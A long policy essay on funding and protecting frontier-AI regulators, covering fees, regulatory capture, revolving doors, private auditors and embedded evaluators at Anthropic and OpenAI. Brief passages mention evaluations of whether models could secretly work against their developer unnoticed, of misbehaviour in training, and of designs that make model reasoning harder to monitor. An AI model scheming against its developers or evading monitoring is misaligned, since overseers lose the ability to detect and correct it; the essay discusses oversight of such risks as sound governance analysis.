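When a developer argues in court that it can't comply with both a state law and a federal one, the state needs lawyers to respond and engineers to explain the evidence. The company can usually afford many more of both. An enforcer's money can come from annual legislative appropriations, fees that companies must pay by law, or contributions whose size the industry controls.

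Funding an agency through appropriations means developers don't pay its staff, but it lets politicians weaken the agency without changing its duties. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A pending House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly how much it would need.

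| Source of money | Who sets the amount | Who could use it as pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The legislature, every year | Politicians who dislike a finding |
| Compulsory fee | The legislature, or an agency under a formula in the statute | Politicians, and companies when the fee comes up for renewal |
| Industry-controlled contribution | The companies, or a board on which they sit | The companies, at any time |

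### Have fees changed regulators' decisions?

In 1992, after years of complaints about slow drug reviews, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The FDA agreed to meet deadlines in return. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first.

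Reviews became much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs. But in the same year Daniel Carpenter, whose test for capture appears above, found with two colleagues that the FDA approved many drugs just before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for these drugs as for others. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate is imprecise, and FDA officials disputed the data. A later study by Carpenter and others found the same pattern.

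The harm in these studies comes from the deadline rather than the fee. But the industry got the deadline by agreeing to pay the fee, and it can ask for new terms every five years. An AI law could avoid both problems by making the fee permanent and letting the enforcer extend a review when a test result is unclear.

Nuclear fees work differently because Congress sets the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2025 and recovered more than four-fifths of it from the companies it licenses. A power company can't reduce the NRC's budget by refusing to pay, but members of Congress can threaten to cut it. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the NRC, thought the agency regulated too heavily and threatened to cut its budget by a third. The NRC soon adopted a new inspection system that concentrated on the largest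 risks. Many engineers thought this change sensible anyway, so the threat may only have sped it up.

Fees are most dangerous when one company pays a large share of them and can switch to another regulator. American banks could choose between federal regulators that were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. One of these regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision, got between 12% and 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual. A Senate investigation found that the office identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 but did little to make the bank correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

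One failure can't show that the fees caused the leniency, but Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found that bank regulators were generally more lenient towards banks that paid more. Fees rose with a bank's size at rates that changed at fixed thresholds, which let the researchers separate the effect of the fee from the effect of size. If five frontier developers shared an AI enforcer's costs equally, each would pay 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid its regulator. But if the law covered every model sold in the country, developers couldn't switch enforcers as easily as banks could.

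The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) combines compulsory fees with some industry control. It is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for about 3,200 American brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives its operating revenue as $1,663 million, of which $990.9 million came from regulatory fees. FINRA's board, which includes people from member firms, must approve every fee change and file it with the SEC for public comment.

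In 2025 the board also returned $150 million to member firms, nearly twice what FINRA took in from fines and other minor sources. FINRA aims to break even over time, so a rebate after a good year is reasonable. But FINRA planned to spend about 10% less in 2026 than it had budgeted for 2025. A board that thought enforcement was too weak could have spent the surplus on investigators.

Critics think FINRA is too weak. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that qualified. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. According to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, the law professor Andrew Tuch read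 the disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that FINRA had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers.

FINRA is harder on individual brokers than on firms. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm. This could mean that FINRA goes easy on the firms that fund it, or more simply that individuals commit most of the violations and have less money for lawyers.

### The Hassabis proposal

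Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the body's funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would have to attract excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

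Hassabis's proposal includes several safeguards. The federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Models below the frontier would be exempt, which partly addresses the worry about small companies. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

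Hassabis's safeguards leave out the most important financial details: who would decide how much each company pays, and whether a company could stop paying after a bad result. A board that "includes" independent experts might still have an industry majority, whereas FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The developers would also help design the first tests, and Hassabis sets no date for the secret tests. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's Code of Practice, wants a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory review.

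In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis, by the companies whose debt they rated. Those companies could choose between agencies, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers. A single compulsory body wouldn't have this problem, but a voluntary one would, because a developer could leave. Nguyen and colleagues would tie money and access together in agreements lasting several years, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools but use only outside money to fund decisions about what counts as safe. They also warn that an independent majority can weaken over time as its members acquire new conflicts of interest.

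Others object to giving a private body so much power, however it is funded. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) would give self-regulation only a narrow role alongside public oversight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would let private bodies write standards and run tests but leave fines and bans to a federal agency. Cato points out that courts are more likely to accept a private regulator if public officials have the final say over whether a company may stay in business.

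In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) defends the FINRA model but would change how companies pay. Firms that supply computing power would pay a levy, with upper and lower limits set by statute, and pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. The four largest suppliers plan to invest about $725 billion in 2026, so a levy of 0.05% of that sum would raise about $363 million, or 36 times CAISSI's appropriation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, so the levy would spread the cost less widely than it seems, but this matters little if the companies can't change the rate.

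Tech Trenches instead proposes public funding, with independent tests from the first day. The early tests are probably more urgent than the source of funds. A statutory levy already prevents developers from cutting the budget, while relying on appropriations could leave the body as poorly funded as CAISSI.

The White House came close to adopting a version of the idea. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator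 Stalls*). The Accord that companies signed in September created no such body.

### What the existing budgets buy

The British AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. At recent exchange rates, the annual budget is nearly nine times the appropriation of CAISI, the American centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one because it counts a temporary federal loan that raises CAISI's funds to about $15 million this year. The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

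The difference seems to affect the results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The American testers may have reported vulnerabilities privately, but they have published little to show it.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. Many of them promote European AI or work on other parts of the AI Act, so far fewer can examine a frontier model. Because the office helps enforce binding rules, it should not depend on developers to interpret their own test results.

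Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. At that rate, CAISSI's whole appropriation would pay for ten people and leave nothing for computers. Most American civil servants can't earn much more than $190,000. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISSI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested hiring them for temporary "tours of duty".

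A government doesn't have to match those salaries to recruit technical staff. The British institute has over 100, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. They get early access to frontier models and a chance to work on safety without a product to sell. But someone who accepts a pay cut for two years may expect to make up for it later, and the most likely employers are the companies whose models they have been testing.

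### Lenient or tough towards a future employer?

Economists make two opposed predictions about how the revolving door between regulator and industry affects enforcement. Officials who hope to work in the industry might weaken enforcement by going easy on companies that could hire them. Or they might strengthen it by being tough and thorough, because companies want to hire people who understand the rules and can argue with regulators.

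The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The data covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms, according to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*.

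Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that firms weren't simply hiring examiners who happened to like their work. The effect was strongest when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions, as you would expect if examiners were thinking about jobs. The patents they granted also covered more and received fewer later citations, a common measure of quality, so the examiners weren't simply better at recognising good inventions.

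Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher than the rest. The exception was the Washington office, where the results better fitted the prediction that lawyers who want such jobs will be lenient.

Research on bank supervisors also gives little support to the idea that banks reward lenient supervisors with jobs. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced careers through online CVs and found that more supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Banks probably wanted people who could help them satisfy the regulators. But the CVs show only when people changed jobs, not how each supervisor had treated the bank that hired them.

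In another study, the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal directly compared the decisions of federal and state supervisors. The two groups took turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule, so neither could choose the easier ones. The federal supervisors lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often. The researchers found no support for the idea that the revolving door explained the states' leniency. Concern for the local economy mattered more, and a shortage of resources also did to some extent.

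CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that the revolving door's effect varies by agency. This is plausibly because officials try to impress future employers with work that those employers can see. An SEC lawyer who wins a hard case gains a public reputation, whereas hardly anyone notices when a patent examiner lets through a weak claim. Finding a dangerous flaw in an AI model is impressive, so testers who want industry jobs have a reason to look hard. A manager who decides not to open an investigation leaves no similar record of their work, and can do a company a favour without harming their own reputation. Restrictions on later jobs are therefore probably more useful for people who decide which cases to bring than for engineers who run the tests.

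Over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they planned to represent companies before the agency, according to Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door*. Like a count of lobbyists, this figure measures the agency's exposure to influence but not whether that influence changed its decisions.

### When officials share the industry's outlook

An official can favour a company without wanting anything from it. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argued that officials are more likely to accept a view from people they see as members of their own group, people with high status, or people they know socially. Kwak applied this to financial regulators before 2008, many of whom sincerely believed that sophisticated banks could manage their own risks.

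After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study its failings. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks where they worked every day. One told him: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." These findings are evidence that supervisors were too close to the banks, but they can't establish how much of the crisis that closeness caused.

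Officials can be culturally captured by the AI industry and still worry about AI's risks. The column in Mint says that staff at the British institute speak privately of their fears about new AI systems, and that many want more government intervention. Safety researchers at the companies often have the same fears. An official who was once a company safety researcher may take catastrophic risks seriously but trust a former colleague's assurance that the safeguards work. An official from an investment firm may assume that rules mostly get in the way of progress.

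Either is hard to prove, since an official may share the industry's view because it is correct. An agency can still check whether its staff are too trusting by giving two reviewers the same test results, telling only one which company made the model, and comparing their conclusions. It could also hire people from aviation safety, computer security and public health, who are less likely to have friends at the developers.

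### What conflict-of-interest rules cost

Federal law already bars senior American officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, although they can work for a company it regulates. This cooling-off period affects behaviour before officials resign. It applies above a certain salary, and Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that unusually many federal employees earned just below that threshold. They estimated that in the agencies with the most regulatory power, 32% of regulators gave up about 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. These officials also issued fewer and less costly rules.

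A stricter rule could ban people from working for any frontier developer for a year after they leave government. Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer and accepts $190,000 from the government. A two-year tour costs her $1.62 million in lost pay. If she then has to spend a year at a university earning $200,000, the total rises by about 50%, to $2.42 million, and some of the best candidates would refuse the job.

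A ban on joining only the developers an engineer had examined would cost much less than a wider ban, since she could still work for a competitor. But this works only if she has examined few developers. If the agency moves its staff to a different developer every year to stop them from growing too close to one company, she would be barred from three developers after three years.

| Rule | What it guards against | Cost in lost expertise |
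|---|---|---|
| One-year ban on joining any developer | Favours in return for a job | High |
| One-year ban on joining the developers an official examined | The same, for the companies most likely to benefit | Low, but higher if staff rotate |
| Selling shares in AI companies | Decisions that raise the value of the official's own shares | High for people who can't sell |
| Higher pay | Part of the attraction of a later industry job | None, but it costs money |

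Divestment rules make officials sell investments that their decisions could affect. These rules are hard on people from privately held companies, who often can't sell their shares without the company's permission. An official who keeps shares in a developer can stay out of decisions about it. But there are so few frontier developers that a penalty for one can raise the value of its rivals, so the official would have to stay out of most important cases. The government could let new officials sell over a fixed period and keep them away from enforcement until they had finished.

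Of these measures, only higher pay both attracts experts and removes some of the temptation. Raising 50 engineers from $190,000 to $400,000 would cost $10.5 million a year, which is more than CAISSI's appropriation but only about a tenth of the budget Obernolte thinks it needs. The engineers would still earn far less than developers pay, so the agency would also need the narrower ban on later jobs.

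The Trump administration applied such rules unevenly. It made the venture capitalist David Sacks its chief adviser on AI and gave senior AI policy work to Sriram Krishnan, who came from Andreessen Horowitz. The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers, which let officials work on matters that could affect their investments if the government judges those investments too small to influence them. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article's suggestion that he was using the job to enrich himself. But the White House removed Collin Burns from the testing centre because he had worked for Anthropic.

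Sacks opposed most AI regulation before he took the job, so his opinions aren't evidence that his investments influenced him. The stronger criticism is that the government gained too little by accepting the conflict. The Associated Press notes that both men were experts in technology investment rather than in testing AI models, the skill that agencies find hardest to hire. Both stepped down in 2026, but Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council. A government that waives its rules for an adviser should publish the waiver, name the expertise it can't get elsewhere, and list the decisions the adviser must stay out of.

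## Choosing, paying and protecting outside evaluators

A government that can't recruit enough engineers could leave much of the testing to outside evaluators, which can pay more than the civil service. But a private evaluator can have a similar conflict of interest to an official who hopes for a job in the industry. It may go easy on a developer that could hire it again or cut off its access. The strength of this temptation depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see, and who controls what it publishes. The best evidence on selection and payment comes from factories in India.

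### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution and then reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules contain several protections that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its certification.

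These protections didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, picked about half at random, and made four changes for those plants:

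1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

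Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting a pollution limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, which kept the plant out of trouble and looked less suspicious than very low ones. The new system made such false readings 80% less likely. Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

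Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. The false reports therefore did not come only from a few dishonest firms that the new system happened to exclude.

Because the four changes were made at the same time, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Pollution is easier to measure twice than an AI system's tendency to deceive people.

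An AI regulator could still copy the repeat measurements by having a government institute rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator had falsified one result, there would be a 20% chance that the institute would rerun that test. With five false results, the chance of rerunning at least one would be 67%, and with ten it would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Reruns can reveal falsification only in tests that give similar results each time. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers is harder to copy because so few organisations can test a frontier model. If there were only three, a developer would still have a one in three chance of getting the evaluator it wanted.

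### Rating agencies and Boeing

Before 2008, credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors, with much worse consequences. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a security made of bundled mortgages didn't deserve the top rating, the bank selling it could go to a more compliant agency. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of that year's top-rated securities were eventually downgraded.

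The bad ratings could have been honest mistakes, since many people who had no client to please also misjudged the housing market. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Competition didn't improve ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

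In 2010 the US Senate voted for a system similar to the Gujarat reform, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to securities. The final law required only further study, and the SEC never created the board.

In aviation, the FAA let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid these representatives, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when a new flight-control system wrongly pushed the nose down, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found that four of the representatives knew about this, but found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The system later contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

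Delegation can be reasonable. The FAA has relied on company engineers for decades because it can't employ enough of its own, and flying became much safer over that time. But an agency that delegates still needs enough expertise to ask about what its delegates leave out. Congress has since required the FAA to approve new delegates and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work.

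### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private organisations regulate AI developers as well as test their systems. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

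This could work faster than an agency that has to design every test itself. Private regulators could pay market salaries, and officials could concentrate on checking a few regulators. Clark's company would be one of the customers, so it matters how freely customers could choose their regulator.

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a milder version in which developers volunteer for certification in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Scholl argues that verifiers in such a market would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price. He accepts that random assignment would reduce this problem, but says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

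The bonuses in Gujarat suggest a way around this dilemma. Auditors there couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. AI evaluators could similarly compete on accuracy, with bonuses or a larger share of assignments going to those whose results best matched the government's reruns.

### What keeps a private regulator vigilant

The way a government pays private regulators can also make them less careful. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, studies this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy the most successful ones. In the model, companies choose between safe and unsafe development, and private regulators choose how much effort to put into detecting unsafe behaviour.

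Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money only if the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught, a scheme they call "vigilant incentives". Paying a bounty for each violation found gives regulators little reason to be careful, because companies learn to adapt to their regulator. They behave well under a careful one, which then finds no violations and earns no bounties.

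Suppose careful testing costs a regulator $2 million more per model than lax testing. Companies behave safely under the careful regulator and unsafely under the lax one, which catches 30% of violations. The government later discovers half of the violations the lax regulator misses. The table shows what each regulator earns per model, on average, after paying for any extra testing.

| Payment | Careful regulator | Lax regulator |
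|---|---|---|
| $10 million for each violation found | A loss of $2 million | $3 million |
| $10 million, unless the government discovers a missed violation | $8 million | $6.5 million |

A lax regulator earns $5 million more than a careful one under the bounty, but $1.5 million less under the second payment. If the government's own checks found fewer than about 29% of the missed violations, the lax regulator would earn more under the second payment too. If they found only 20%, the payment would have to exceed $14 million per model to make careful testing more profitable.

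These results come from a model, so they show which incentives could work rather than how real regulators behave. They do help explain the failure of the rating agencies, whose mistakes took years to come to light and had too few consequences for them. So a government that uses private regulators still has to pay to build its own expertise, which it needs to catch those that cut corners.

Legislators have drafted several versions of private verification. California's SB 813, in its early 2025 form, would have let the attorney general license private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence makes a lenient verifier more valuable to developers, so letting them choose their own verifier is risky. Another California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with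 the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would help the state find and exclude bad auditors, but Gujarat also certified its auditors, and that did not prevent lenient audits. SB 315 in Illinois would require outside audits as part of a frontier safety law. Compulsory audits prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but a developer that picks its own auditor can still choose a lenient one.

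### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that embedded evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to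 approve the full text of reports. But Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms closer to Amodei's promise. Six employees of METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. Reuters reported that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

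Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions and evaluators can dispute them publicly |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar rights to the second tier |

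SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. A trial period is reasonable because new evaluators may need time to learn how to handle dangerous information. But while an evaluator's first findings are subject to approval, its hope of moving up also gives it a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. A fixed date for moving up, or a decision by someone outside the company, would reduce that pressure.

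METR's access has grown considerably. For an earlier review of one chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, METR worked from a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the chapter that included five passages not in the public one, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator that depends on answers to its questions can easily miss a problem it didn't think to ask about, but access to internal systems lets it look for itself.

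Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Protecting customers' privacy is sensible. The exception for privileged information is easier to abuse, because a company can ask its lawyers to run an internal investigation and then claim the results are confidential legal advice. A model's architecture could also matter for safety, for example if a new design made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

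**Who pays.** METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, so no developer can threaten its budget by ending a contract. It relies on donations, and its *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models), which its *Featured Research* page says it uses in its evaluations, research and engineering. METR could buy some of the tokens, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models.

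Anthropic's other main arrangement looks more like the old system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026).

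Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue. But Faculty, the much smaller Accenture business that leads the work, could depend on the money far more. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a report that frightened customers could reduce Accenture's own sales.

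**Who controls publication.** Two reports METR released on 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, are the best evidence so far of what Anthropic will let it publish. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The criticism came at an awkward time, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. However, Anthropic describes these reviews as separate from the embedded evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

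Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The safety argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. An opinion column in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and recording the reasons for each redaction. That would keep dangerous details secret without giving the developer the final say.

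An evaluator may also soften its own report. METR and Redwood said that when drafting and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. Their candour is useful, but it shows that a company can influence a report without a veto if it can decline to invite the evaluator next time.

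Others doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. James Kwak would expect cultural capture in this setting. METR's November criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, but people can criticise their friends' estimates and still share a blind spot with them.

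### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says none of the evaluators can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her objection that an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly be an employee.

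| Evaluator | What it will assess | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
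| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms come largely from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the work but notes that nobody will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, even though such checks were the main purpose of the original pledge.

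Apollo's six staff will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against false rumours, and Apollo can say publicly if OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim. But the employee's information may be hard to verify, especially if OpenAI can withhold documents on grounds of security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. Employees may also hesitate to speak after OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn.

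OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Six weeks of access is a reasonable pilot, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that independent experts had examined OpenAI's safety practices as a whole.

OpenAI also says these agreements support its promises under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the Accord lets each company decide how outsiders will check its controls, OpenAI could claim to comply whether it adopted Anthropic's terms or its own. A clause setting minimum terms for access and publication would make such claims easier to test. The EU's Code of Practice similarly calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means.

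### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments station inside large banks. A bank examiner works for the state and can demand records, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The examiner's agency can also order the bank to change its practices. METR has none of these powers, but it can publish its findings, which American bank examiners can't do because their reports are confidential.

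Supervision seems to make banks safer. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that banks which received more attention from the Federal Reserve held less risky loans than similar banks, but did not have lower profits or slower growth. In 1983, a federal regulator of savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and the office lost much of its supervisory staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the associations it supervised then took more risks and were more likely to fail.

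Both studies measure the overall effect of supervision backed by legal powers, so they don't show that placing examiners permanently inside a bank helps. In 2013, foreign supervisors who reviewed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, worried that resident examiners could lose their objectivity. David Beim had already found that examiners at the New York Fed deferred to banks. The OCC moves its lead examiners to a different large bank every five years to limit this risk. Rotation could be harder for METR, which is so small that it might struggle to replace six experienced people.

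Evaluators with physical access can still miss a problem. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, when the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information from the OCC and that examiners had not followed up when regular reports stopped arriving. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found the problems but acted too slowly, and 31 supervisory findings were still unresolved when the bank collapsed in 2023.

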